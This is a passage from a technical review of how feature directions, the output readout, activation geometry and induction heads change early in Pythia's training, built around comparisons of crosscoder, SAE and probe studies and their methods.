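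In the same paper, the researchers used crosscoders to compare Pythia-1B at 1 billion tokens (around step 500), 4 billion (around step 2,000) and 286 billion, and estimated how much each feature contributed to correct agreement at each point. The important features were mainly shared between the last two checkpoints. The few that mattered at the first and last checkpoints but not the middle one were harder to interpret. There was also substantial overlap across all three, so the model didn't replace its whole mechanism. Still, the features in use around step 2,000 resembled the final set more than those in use around step 500 did.

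*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a change in the same period without using activations. It studied the readout, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Each token's score is the dot product of its row in this matrix with the hidden state. The paper fitted a crosscoder to these rows at 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B.

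For every pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they computed six measures of change, including how much the decoder vectors changed in length and how far they rotated, and combined them into a score that is high only when several measures rise together. In all three models, the score peaked between step 512 and about step 1,600. The peak was higher than expected under a circular-shift null that moves each measure separately (p = 0.005 in the two smaller models and p = 0.04 in the largest), and 20 of 21 dictionaries gave the same window. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, at a similar fraction of the run, but this peak wasn't clearly above chance (p = 0.12).

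This makes it less likely that the choice of text produced the early change in Pythia. The date is a little less precise than the peak suggests, because measures of the readout that don't use a dictionary changed most in the intervals ending at step 256 or 512. The readout is also in the last layer, while Ge and colleagues measured the middle of the model, so the two studies agree on when Pythia reorganised but not necessarily on which directions turned.

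### Gradual formation and continuing drift

Xu and colleagues applied SAE-Track, their method of starting each SAE from the previous one, to Pythia-410M. They concluded that most features form gradually and that directions drift over much of training.

To measure formation, they took the 25 tokens in context that activate a feature most strongly at the end of training, then went back and looked at the model's activations for those same tokens at earlier checkpoints. Their progress measure is

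Mᵢ(t) = mean cosine among these activations − mean cosine among random activations

The score is high when the model represents the 25 examples as similar to one another. Features for a single token, such as "century", scored high from the start. Features for broader concepts started low, rose smoothly and levelled off.

This doesn't contradict an abrupt turn, because rotating all activations together leaves Mᵢ(t) unchanged. In principle, the activations for a concept's examples could cluster slowly while the whole group rotates quickly.

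Xu and colleagues also plotted progress on a logarithmic axis, where steps 512 to 2,000 take up about 12% of the width, compared with 1% on a linear axis. "Gradual" here therefore means smooth across doublings of training time, so most of the change could still happen very early.

Xu and colleagues tracked directions by comparing each feature's decoder vector with its final version. Similarity started low, rose quickly and then levelled off near 1. So they also found a period of fast turning with SAE-Track, but their examples of this middle phase come from roughly steps 5,000 to 11,000, later than the crosscoder's turn. The method could cause some of the delay, because each SAE starts from the previous one's directions and trains on only 5 or 15 million more tokens, compared with 300 million for the first SAE.

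To check this, they ran the procedure backwards, starting from the final checkpoint. In that order, any lag would carry late directions into earlier checkpoints, making the early directions look too similar to the final ones. The overall pattern stayed the same, which is good evidence that the turning isn't just an artifact of the forward order.

A feature's direction continues to drift after its meaning has stabilised, which matters to anyone using an old probe. Xu and colleagues judged whether the meaning was stable by reading the examples that activated each feature most. A numbered feature in SAE-Track can also switch to a different concept, so a large turn early in training may reflect such a switch.

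### Old directions in a trained model

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, separated what a feature responds to from the direction it writes. They trained independent SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They then ran each pair of neighbouring checkpoints on the same 20,000 tokens and matched features by the correlation between their activations, accepting matches with a correlation of at least 0.5.

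The study focuses on features that lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0 (51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M). At step 1,000, their firing patterns already correlated strongly with the final ones, but their decoder vectors were close to random relative to the final vectors and only lined up with them over the rest of training.

Firing patterns are stable early partly because the researchers kept only features whose firing stayed similar between checkpoints. They set no such condition on direction. The finding that firing settles by step 1,000 therefore applies to 51 persistent features, only 2% of the 2,408 active at the end. Of the features present at step 1,000, 43% of the quarter that fired most broadly survived to the final checkpoint, compared with 0.6% of the quarter that fired most selectively.

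Stecher and colleagues next tested whether the change in direction affects the model's predictions. In the final Pythia-160M, they replaced the decoder vectors of all 51 features with their step-1,000 versions and changed nothing else. This raised the prediction loss by 0.96 nats, compared with a final loss of about 2.9. Removing the 51 features raised it by 0.90 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 1.26. In Pythia-410M, using the old vectors raised the loss by 0.61 nats, and removing the features raised it by 0.52.

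These numbers are about what one would expect if the old vector is at right angles to the current one. If a feature should add 3 units along its current direction, an old vector that is θ degrees off adds 3 cos θ units along it. At 90 degrees that is zero, the same as if the feature were missing. The 3 units are added along the old direction instead, where they can do further damage.

Replacing only the encoder rows, the weights that detect each feature in the activations, raised the loss by 0.58 nats in the smaller model and 0.44 in the larger. These increases were smaller than those from restoring the old output directions. An encoder row works much like a linear probe, so replacing the encoder rows is more similar to applying an old probe to a later model.

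But these tests provide little evidence about the concepts people usually probe for. Stecher and colleagues divided the 51 features in Pythia-160M by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 19 low-confidence features, which mostly respond to fragments of characters, encoding errors and similar byte-level patterns, raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Removing the 32 more interpretable features, such as those for discourse markers and word endings, raised it by 0.001 nats. The interval for the first group is very wide (0.06 to 2.55), but nearly all the measured effect of removal comes from features that don't represent a recognisable concept.

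The transplant also cannot test turning for 14 of the 51 features, because they were not present at step 1,000 and so had no earlier concept direction to restore.

### How much of the disagreement comes from method

| Study | Checkpoints | How features correspond | Text per dictionary | What the directions did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 32, of which 20 are before step 10,000 | Shared strengths at all checkpoints | 800 million tokens | Became nearly orthogonal around step 1,000, then turned more slowly |
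| Xu and colleagues | All up to step 22,000, then every 5,000 steps | Each SAE starts from the previous one | 300 million tokens, then 5 or 15 million | Started unlike the final directions, approached them quickly, then levelled off |
| Stecher and colleagues | 7, with none between steps 1,000 and 10,000 | Independent SAEs, matched by firing pattern | At most 256,000 tokens | Near random at step 1,000, then approached the final directions until the end |

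The sharpest apparent conflict is over step 1,000. Ge and colleagues report that directions after the turn already resemble the final ones, whereas Stecher and colleagues found almost no resemblance at step 1,000. This may be because step 1,000 is in the middle of the turn, as the readout results also suggest. The next checkpoint in the seven-checkpoint study is step 10,000, so a turn that was mostly over by step 2,000 would look the same in that study as one that took until step 10,000.

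Fitting SAEs independently also adds noise, because two SAEs trained on identical activations with different random seeds learn partly different features. He and colleagues preferred a crosscoder for this reason. Stecher and colleagues also used very little training data for the size of their SAEs, which have about 49,000 features each for Pythia-160M. They repeated the analysis with other seeds and with more training, and the number of persistent features varied by at most 12% across seeds. That supports the existence of the group but doesn't establish how closely the decoder vectors of matched features should agree when the model hasn't changed. To get that missing baseline, they could fit two SAEs to the same checkpoint, match their features by firing pattern and measure the cosines. The transplant needs the same control, because a vector from a different SAE might do damage even if it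 came from the final checkpoint.

Seed noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The same recipe produced every SAE, so seed noise should affect the comparisons at steps 1,000 and 80,000 about equally. Yet similarity to the final directions rose over training. Some of that rise must come from the model, unless the recipe works much worse on early checkpoints.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) avoided the seed problem by fitting a single SAE to one layer of Pythia-70M at step 3,000 and applying it unchanged at step 143,000, the end of training. The SAE's explained variance fell from 0.91 to −0.86, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. Applying one Procrustes rotation to the activations raised it to 0.73.

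The size of this rotation gives a rough average angle. For a rotation matrix R in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d(1 − c)

where c is the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version. McCann's value of 16.81 with d = 512 gives c = 0.72, or about 44 degrees. (Models trained from different random seeds gave 32.0, which corresponds to 90 degrees.) The estimate counts all directions equally, including ones along which activations hardly vary and the rotation is poorly determined. But it does suggest that the slow phase adds up to a substantial turn, even though it takes 140,000 steps.

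This makes the three tracking studies easier to reconcile. A fast change near step 1,000, followed by a slow drift of some tens of degrees, would produce Ge and colleagues' result, and the drift would be large enough for the other two studies to detect later. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found a similar slowdown in BERT using refitted probes, which don't depend on a dictionary.

High cosines between dictionaries also need careful interpretation. McCann matched SAE features between separately trained Pythia-70M models and got average cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 between decoder vectors in the intermediate layers, but an SAE from one model failed badly on another. If the models differ by a random rotation, as he argues, the best match for a feature among about 4,000 others should have a cosine of around 0.16. The measured cosines may be much higher because the SAEs began from the same random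 weights and moved little from them.

### Turning or appearing

A model has no direction for a concept until its activations vary with that concept, even if a dictionary assigns the concept a vector. This is a serious problem for the claim that directions turn near step 1,000, because the features in Ge and colleagues' plot only begin to form around then. Before that, the features' decoder vectors are mostly very short.

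The angle of such a short vector is unreliable, just as it is when two class means lie close together. Suppose a feature's true contribution at step 512 is 0.02 units long and points along its final direction, and the crosscoder's fitting error adds 0.05 units at right angles to it. The measured vector is then 68 degrees from the final direction, even though the true direction is the same. With a true contribution of 1 unit, the same error would turn the measured vector by less than 3 degrees.

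The crosscoder's initialization may add to the problem. Ge and colleagues gave each feature the same random decoder vector at every checkpoint before fitting. At checkpoints where a feature is absent, fitting does little to push its vector in any particular direction, so the early vectors may keep some of their starting direction while the later ones move to fit the activations. The early vectors would then resemble one another and be nearly orthogonal to the later ones, as in the plot. Nobody has tested how large this effect is.

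The crosscoder uses the same feature strengths at every checkpoint, and two thirds of the checkpoints are at step 1,000 or later, so its features mainly reflect distinctions that the later model makes. An early decoder vector therefore shows only how the early model's activations on inputs that the later model treats as alike differ from its activations on other inputs. If the early model doesn't make that distinction, the vector should have length zero.

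Ge and colleagues' own comparison with refitted probes supports this, since the probes did worse where decoder vectors were shorter. Even a refitted probe would therefore often have had little to detect before step 1,000. Most emergent features are better described as appearing than as turning.

Features that exist both before and after step 1,000 would give a cleaner test. One could select features whose decoder vectors exceed a length cutoff at both step 512 and step 2,000, such as the 0.3 that Ge and colleagues use elsewhere, then compare the angle between each feature's two vectors with a split-half baseline. The first two layers would suit this test because most of their features exist from initialisation.

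Some evidence suggests that at least one concept was present early and later became readable along a new direction. He et al. fitted probes to the last hidden state of Pythia-6.9B to detect whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. By step 512 the probes were close to perfect. Probes that saw only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance, so the model had already computed the subject's number. But the model's own readout, which has to score "are" above "is" after a plural subject, was still at chance. He et al. then applied the readouts from other intermediate checkpoints to the same hidden states, and even the best did no better.

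This resembles comparing frozen and refitted probes, but backwards in time. The difference between the rows for "are" and "is" is a fixed direction that the model uses later in training to get agreement right. At step 512, the same kind of direction failed, although a fresh probe could read the answer from the same hidden states. By step 1,000 the final direction worked well, at least in Pythia-1B, where the final readout was right in 92.5% of cases on that checkpoint's hidden states, compared with 80% for the checkpoint's own readout.

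The test doesn't prove that the concept turned. The model may have kept the old direction for subject number and added a second one that the readout could use. An offset can also produce chance accuracy. A readout that scores "is" above "are" for every sentence gets half the cases right, even if plural subjects reliably narrow the gap. An AUROC for the difference between the two scores would rule that out. The angle between probes refitted at steps 512 and 2,000 would measure any turn directly.

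## Why the early turn happens

Several other things change in Pythia at about the same time as its feature directions. By step 1,000 the model has nearly finished learning simple word statistics, the overall shape of its activation space is changing, its readout is reorganising, and the learning rate is approaching its peak. Any of these could contribute to the turn, but they overlap too much for timing alone to identify the cause. An explanation also has to cover why features turn much more slowly after about step 2,000, even though most of the model's learning is still to come.

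### The end of simple word statistics

A model can lower its loss a long way while using almost no context. It can learn how often each token occurs (unigram statistics) and how often each token follows the one before it (bigram statistics). Ge and colleagues measured how closely Pythia's predictions matched both. They estimated the true frequencies from 10 million tokens of text and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

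D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P is the model's predicted distribution and Q is the true one. The divergence is zero when the two match.

In Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, both divergences fell quickly to low values just before features began to form. Meanwhile, the training loss came close to the lowest value a model could reach with these statistics alone. Ge and colleagues hypothesize that the early drop in loss comes from word statistics and needs few distinct features. Once that source of improvement runs out, the model can only do better by representing more of the context, so it starts to form features.

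Their other evidence is the total dimensionality of the features. For feature i with decoder vector dᵢ, and d̂ᵢ the same vector scaled to length 1, the dimensionality is

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, and two equally long features on the same line score 0.5 each. The total score across all features fell and then rose around the time of the turn, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the largest dictionary for Pythia-160M. The total followed the same pattern in Pythia-6.9B but was lower. Ge and colleagues think the model compresses the features it had at initialisation to make room for new ones.

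But the measure depends on lengths as well as angles. Suppose a feature's vector has length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.3 with one other vector, which has length 1. Its score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1. If it grows to length 1 without turning, its score rises to 1 / (1 + 0.09) = 0.92. The vectors for new features lengthen after step 1,000, so the total could rise then even if no direction turned.

The hypothesis plausibly explains why most emergent features seem to appear around step 1,000. It's less clear how it would explain why existing directions turn. The evidence is also only a match in timing, because Ge and colleagues didn't train models on data with harder or easier word statistics to see whether the features moved.

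### Collapse and expansion of the activation space

The whole activation space might also change shape and take the concept directions with it. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked this shape using effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions the activations really use. They ran 15,000 pieces of web text through each checkpoint, took the last token's hidden state each time, and found the principal axes of the resulting cloud of points. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along axis i, then

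effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two axes with equal shares of the variance give an effective rank of 2. If one axis has 90% and the other 10%, the effective rank is 1.38.

In both Pythia and OLMo 2, the effective rank first collapsed while the learning rate was warming up. At step 1,000, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 still repeated "dark" or "very large" in loops. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold, while the model's outputs increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in its training data. Later the rank shrank again, and accuracy improved on questions that depend on longer context. The loss fell almost steadily throughout. Intermediate layers went through the same phases, including the layers where Ge and colleagues found the turn.

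Warmup ends at step 1,430 in Pythia, so the turn falls near the end of the collapse or the start of the expansion. An expansion could easily turn a concept direction. When activations vary mostly along one axis, the difference between two classes will usually lie mostly along that axis too. If harmful and harmless requests differ by (1, 0) after the collapse, and the expansion adds a difference of 3 along a second axis, the new difference is (1, 3) and the concept direction has turned by 72 degrees.

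Effective rank can't show whether this happened, because rotating all the activations leaves every pᵢ the same, so directions can turn without changing it. A change in effective rank is not enough to produce a fast turn either. The later switch from expansion to compression is also a large change in shape, but Ge and colleagues' features turned only gradually during it.

The axes with the most variance may also matter little for the concepts of interest. When Li and colleagues kept only the top 10 axes in Pythia-1B, accuracy on four-option science questions fell from 84% to 23%, about chance. Removing only those 10 axes left accuracy at 85%. Effective rank gives the most weight to the high-variance axes, so it can change a lot while the information the model uses changes little.

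Li and colleagues also built a small linear model to find out what causes the phases. The model, trained by gradient descent, scores classes by multiplying a feature matrix by a readout matrix. All three phases appeared when some classes were more common than others and the features had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both conditions. When either condition was missing, the representation only expanded and levelled off.

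In this model, the common classes separate first, and the main axes of the features and the readout turn until they line up. The space then expands as predictions for common classes become more confident. Finally, the rare classes separate, mostly along axes that are already strong, which lowers the effective rank. The initial alignment comes closest to a mechanism for an early turn.

The equations also show how tightly the features and the readout depend on each other. If A holds the predicted probabilities minus the correct answers, and η is the learning rate, the rates of change are

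df/dt = −ηAWᵀ and dW/dt = −ηfᵀA

It follows that fᵀf and WWᵀ change at exactly the same rate:

d(fᵀf)/dt = d(WWᵀ)/dt = −η(WAᵀf + fᵀAWᵀ)

If the features and the readout start with the same principal axes and strengths, they stay matched throughout training, so in this simplified setting it makes little sense to ask which one caused the other to turn. This may not carry over to transformers, which have many nonlinear layers and use a different optimiser. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

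These equations don't rely on a warmup schedule, so the early collapse may not need one. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) has some related evidence from models trained on time series. With random starting weights, effective rank collapsed in all 28 layers together. With weights from a language model, effective rank fell only moderately on the time-series data and rose in the middle layers, but it collapsed on text. The collapse therefore depends at least partly on the starting weights.

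### How the readout reorganises

The readout could affect the middle layers because it determines which way training pushes the hidden states. If the model gives token v a probability pᵥ, and wᵥ is that token's row in the readout, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last hidden state is

Σᵥ pᵥwᵥ − w_c

where c is the correct token. Gradient descent moves the hidden state towards the correct token's row and away from the probability-weighted average of all the rows. When the rows move, the push changes direction, and backpropagation carries that change to the earlier layers.

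In the crosscoders that He and colleagues fitted to these rows, each feature represents a group of tokens whose rows share a direction. The crosscoders explained 81% to 92% of the variance.

Their reorganisation score, which peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600 in all three Pythia models, combines the changes in the decoder vectors' lengths and directions with four other measures:

- how much the features' activation rates change
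- how far the decoder vectors move towards or away from their final directions
- how much the set of longest decoder vectors changes
- how many features reach their greatest length

The researchers add up each of the six measures over a window of training whose last step is about 3.2 times its first. They rescale each total to between 0 and 1 and take the geometric mean, which is low if any total is close to zero.

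For the circular-shift null, He and colleagues moved each of the six series by its own random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning. This keeps every series' peaks but breaks their alignment. They did it 200 times and computed

p = (1 + number of shifted scores at least as high as the real one) / 201

The p-value of 0.005 for the two smaller Pythia models is the lowest possible with 200 shifted scores, and means that none of them matched the real one. The 0.04 for Pythia-6.9B corresponds to about 7 matches, and the 0.12 for OLMo 2 to about 23.

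The result for the largest Pythia model is also less stable than one would expect from its p-value. When He et al. resampled the features 400 times, the early window ranked first 370 times in Pythia-160M but only 222 times in Pythia-6.9B, where steps 9,000 to 28,000 ranked first 134 times.

The null has a weakness too, because it tests whether the six measures peak together, and all six come from the same decoder vectors. A feature that grows quickly changes the length of its vector and may also enter the set of longest vectors, so some peaks are likely to coincide even without a wider reorganisation.

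The model loses some early structure during the window. In Pythia-160M, features that peaked by step 128 still had at least 98% of their greatest length at step 256, on average, but only 29% by step 3,000. Meanwhile, the readout's rows were becoming organised by meaning. When He and colleagues fitted probes to the rows for 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, the median balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 at initialisation to 0.87 at the end of training. Accuracy for 33 of the categories rose most between steps 128 and 1,000. The readout had therefore begun to organise by meaning before most middle-layer features appeared. This is compatible with the readout driving those features, but the hidden states were changing over the same steps.

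### Subject number at step 512

The best example of the readout lagging behind the hidden states is still the choice between "are" and "is". He and colleagues used 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", combining the singular and plural forms of 20 nouns with eight phrases ending in a singular noun.

At step 512, a single-direction probe correctly identified whether the subject was singular or plural in 93% of cases in Pythia-6.9B and 97% in Pythia-1B, while both models' outputs were right 50% of the time.

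A pure bigram model would also score exactly 50%. Its prediction depends only on the last word, "cabinet", so it gives the same answer whether the subject was "key" or "keys" and gets one of them right. The outputs at step 512 are therefore what would be expected from a model that had learned only word statistics, but the hidden states already contained more than those statistics. A model may therefore already have other features during the bigram phase that Ge and colleagues measured in the outputs.

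The output can change even when the hidden states don't. Suppose the last hidden state is (1, 2) after a plural subject and (−1, 2) after a singular one. A probe can read the subject's number perfectly from the first coordinate. If the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (0, −1), the score for "are" minus the score for "is" is −2 in both cases, so the model always answers "is". If the row difference then changes to (3, −1), the score differences become 1 and −5, and both answers are right.

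The lag may have been short, since the models' own outputs had also improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in this test. The lag also doesn't occur for every concept. For the choice between "herself" and "himself", Pythia-6.9B's probe was at only 63% at step 512, and the probe and the output improved together.

He and colleagues also measured the lag on ordinary text by decoding old hidden states with newer readouts. In Pythia-1B, the readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss on hidden states from step 256 by 1.50 nats and on those from step 512 by 0.15 nats. Aligning the readouts with Procrustes didn't change which one worked best for these hidden states, so a shared rotation can't explain the lag.

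But only 2.3% of the predicted tokens were English, compared with about 97% of Pythia's training data. On the English text, the best readout gained 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512. The lag was therefore small on the kind of text that dominates training, which makes a lagging readout a weaker explanation for a turn that affects most features.

Procrustes alignment had the opposite effect on subject number. When He and colleagues rotated Pythia-1B's final readout to match the one from step 1,000 as closely as possible, the readout's accuracy on that step's hidden states fell from 92.5% to 56.6%.

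The final readout worked well on the hidden states from step 1,000 without the rotation, and applying the rotation ruined it. If the hidden states and the readout had simply rotated together after that step, the readout should have failed until the rotation realigned it. The result suggests that the direction for subject number in the last hidden state stayed roughly in place from step 1,000 onwards. The rotation had to fit about 50,000 rows at once, so it could easily move this one direction out of place. This fits a turn that was largely over by step 1,000, though the evidence covers only one concept in the last layer of one model.

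### Learning-rate warmup

Pythia's learning rate rises linearly during warmup, which ends at step 1,430, so the turn happens while the rate is high and still climbing. Because all the Pythia models share this schedule and turn at about the same step, comparing them can't separate the effect of warmup from the other causes.

The learning rate limits how far directions can move, so its sum over a stretch of training roughly measures how much they could have turned. Up to step 512, the sum equals about 92 steps at the peak rate. Between steps 512 and 2,000, it equals about 1,193, or 13 times as much. Warmup alone could explain why little turned before step 512 and much more turned soon after. But it can't explain the slowdown that followed, because the learning rate was at or near its peak over the next 1,488 steps, which allowed even more movement.

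He and colleagues tested both the readout's learning rate and the warmup by training four 31-million-parameter models with Pythia's architecture. All four started from the same weights and trained on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, and the fourth had half the usual warmup. The researchers then fitted crosscoders to the readout rows of each model.

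| Readout learning rate | Warmup steps | Median step at which features peak | Step with the largest change in feature lengths | Final validation loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 1,430 | 128 | 2,048 | 3.405 |
| 1× | 1,430 | 64 | 1,024 | 3.381 |
| 4× | 1,430 | 32 | 512 | 3.369 |
| 1× | 715 | 64 | 1,024 | 3.350 |

With a higher learning rate, the readout developed earlier, and the model's outputs caught up sooner with what a probe could read from its hidden states. The probe here predicted how common the next token was, a much coarser property than subject number. The gap closed by step 1,024 in every run except the one with the slowest readout, where it took until step 2,048. Final losses differed by less than 0.06 nats. Because the first three runs differ in only one setting, they are good causal evidence that the readout's learning rate affects when it develops.

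Halving the warmup didn't change when either event happened, but this is only weak evidence that warmup doesn't matter. Suppose the readout reaches a given stage once the sum of its learning rates over all steps so far reaches a fixed value. During a warmup of T steps, with the readout's learning rate multiplied by k, that sum at step t is proportional to kt²/T, so the readout reaches the stage at a step proportional to √(T/k).

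Under this assumption, a fourfold increase in the readout's learning rate halves the step at which the turn happens, matching the shift in the table. Halving the warmup divides that step by only 1.4. Checkpoints in this part of the runs were at powers of two, so a shift that small could easily go unnoticed. The shorter warmup did lower the model's validation loss at step 1,024 by 0.52 nats compared with the full warmup, and it brought the model's outputs early in training closer to what the probe could read.

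These runs can't show what turned Pythia's middle-layer features, because He and colleagues fitted crosscoders only to the readout. Even for the readout, the dates in the table refer only to the lengths of the feature vectors. The rotation of those vectors didn't follow the same order, and in three of the four runs it peaked late, in the longest interval between checkpoints. Each setting had only one training run. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these small models, compared with 10% in Pythia-1B, so the readout's learning rate may matter less in larger models.

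He and colleagues have released the checkpoints, so others could measure the middle layers of the same runs. If the features there turn at the same step whatever the readout's learning rate, the readout probably isn't the cause. If they turn earlier when the readout learns faster, that result would be harder to interpret, because the whole model would have learned faster too. At step 128, the loss with the fastest readout was 1.20 nats below the baseline, so that model may have finished learning word statistics sooner.

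The released checkpoints include a fifth run, with a warmup of 5,720 steps. He and colleagues left it out of their comparison because training stopped at step 4,769, before the learning rate peaked. But if the accumulated learning rate determines when the readout develops, a warmup four times as long should double the number of steps this takes. That is a shift of one full checkpoint, which is large enough to detect.

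## Induction-head formation and stage detection

Pythia's induction heads also form early in training, so they are another possible cause of the turn in feature directions near step 1,000. Researchers can tell when these heads form from attention patterns, and they can date stages of training from the loss landscape without knowing beforehand what the model is learning. Neither method uses concept directions, so researchers can test whether the directions change at a transition without having used them to date it.

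### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which a small model's tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again later, "urs" is a good guess for the next token, even if the model never saw the name in training. Two attention heads in different layers can produce this guess together:

1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head looks one position back and adds information about "D" to the residual stream. That position now has a record of which token came before it.
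2. At the second "D", an induction head in a later layer searches for positions whose record matches "D". It finds the first "urs".
3. The induction head copies information about "urs" to the current position, which raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

The induction head depends on the record from step 1, so a model normally needs at least two layers to form this circuit.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues made the circuit well known in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They found that induction heads appeared abruptly and early in training in models of any size with at least two layers. At the same time, the loss curve showed a small bump and the models became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads are the main source of this ability. Yin and Steinhardt later attributed learning from a few examples in the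 prompt mostly to a different set of heads.

A new circuit of this kind doesn't have to rotate any existing concept direction. If harmfulness lies along the first coordinate and the previous-token head writes along the second, an old harmfulness probe gives the same scores as before. If the head also writes along the first coordinate, but by the same amount for harmful and harmless text, only the probe's threshold can stop working. The concept direction rotates only if the head's average output differs between harmful and harmless text.

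### When induction heads form

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) worked out a formula for when induction heads form. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the number of sequences per batch (B) and tokens per sequence (C). They also included six Pythia models.

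To detect induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of up to 50 tokens, repeated once. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention that each token in the second copy pays to the token after its first occurrence. They followed the best head's score through training, fitted three straight segments to the curve, and took the first bend as the point where induction heads emerge. Across 35 models, the step at which this happened was roughly

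U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

When the batch size doubles, induction heads form after about 23% fewer steps but about 55% more tokens. Model size had no detectable effect on this timing.

Pythia's batches hold 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. The formula predicts that induction heads emerge at about step 390, or step 410 with less rounded coefficients. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the formula to three other measures, including how often the model completes the repeated pattern correctly, and those fits give steps between about 320 and 450.

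| Event in Pythia | Step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads begin to form, from the formula of Aoyama and colleagues | 390–410 | 0.8–0.9 billion |
| Olsson and colleagues' range for other models, converted to Pythia's steps | 480–1,430 | 1–3 billion |
| Feature directions turn | between 512 and 2,000 | 1.1–4.2 billion |
| Warmup ends | 1,430 | 3.0 billion |
| Previous-token features appear in Pythia-6.9B | about 1,000–5,000 | 2–10 billion |
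| Most induction features appear in Pythia-6.9B | 10,000–100,000 | 21–210 billion |

The date is approximate, and it isn't a true prediction because the Pythia models were part of the fit. The effect of batch size also seems to level off as batches grow. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch from 128 to 512 sequences should cut the number of steps by 40% according to the formula, but in runs with three seeds it fell by only about 16%, from 970 to 810. Pythia's batches are larger still, so its induction heads may emerge somewhat later than step 400. The converted range from Olsson and colleagues is even rougher, since the number of tokens needed depends on each run's batch size and sequence length.

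The bend in the curve also marks only the start of the rise. The heads keep strengthening while the feature directions turn and the learning rate is still climbing, so timing alone can't separate induction heads from the other possible causes.

Training Pythia on shorter sequences could separate the formation of induction heads from the learning of word statistics. The formula implies that cutting the sequences to 512 tokens while keeping the batch at 1,024 sequences would delay induction heads to around step 940. But each step would then contain a quarter as many tokens, which would probably delay the learning of word statistics too.

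Varying how repetitive the training text is would be a cleaner way to test whether induction heads cause feature directions to rotate. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping batch size and sequence length fixed. Less repetition made the induction heads weaker without clearly changing when they emerged, and at a share of 30%, none formed. If feature directions still rotated at the usual step in a model trained on such text, induction heads couldn't be the cause.

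### Why induction features come later

Ge and colleagues searched the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B for features that match the two parts of the circuit. They counted a feature as a previous-token feature if the same token came just before more than 80% of its activations, while the tokens it activated on varied. An induction feature had to activate on the second occurrence of a token but not the first, when the same token followed both times, as when "urs" follows "D" twice. This pattern had to appear at least 20 times within the feature's 20 strongest examples.

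Previous-token features appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the circuit, since an induction head depends on the previous-token head's output. But the induction features appeared about 25 to 250 times later than the formula predicts induction heads will emerge.

These results are compatible because one measures a head and the other measures features. The prefix-matching score comes from the best head in the model, tested on random tokens. The crosscoder reads one layer on natural text, so it misses the output of heads in later layers. An early induction head could also write "urs" along a direction that the model already uses to predict "urs" in other contexts. A feature for that direction would activate even without repetition, so it would fail the rule. The features that appear after step 10,000 are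 probably more specialised ones built on a mechanism that already works.

This weakens one possible explanation of the early turn. Even if induction heads help to turn Pythia's directions near step 1,000, most of the specialised induction features can't, because they don't exist yet.

### The local learning coefficient

Researchers can easily tell when induction heads form during training because they know what to look for. The local learning coefficient (LLC) offers a way to date changes that nobody has described yet. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions.

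Take a set of weights at a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and the LLC (λ) determines how quickly:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m is a second geometric quantity, equal to 1 in the examples below.

If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a circle with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, the area is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the first region a hundredfold but the second only tenfold. The second minimum is more degenerate, meaning the weights can move more freely with little increase in loss. A weight that the model doesn't use adds nothing to λ. The LLC is therefore somewhat like a count of the weights in use, and researchers often treat it as a measure of the solution's complexity. The LLC differs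 from ordinary curvature, since 5w² is more sharply curved than w² but has the same LLC.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a language model. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use an estimate based on random exploration. They start at a checkpoint w* and take many small steps, each combining a gradient step, some random noise, and a pull back towards w*. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

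λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The factor nβ sets how strongly sampling is biased toward low loss. In a degenerate region, the sampler can move around without the loss rising much, so the estimate is low. For a single weight with loss wᵏ (k even), ignoring the pull, the average loss is exactly 1/(k·nβ), so the estimate is 1/k. This gives the correct values of ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴.

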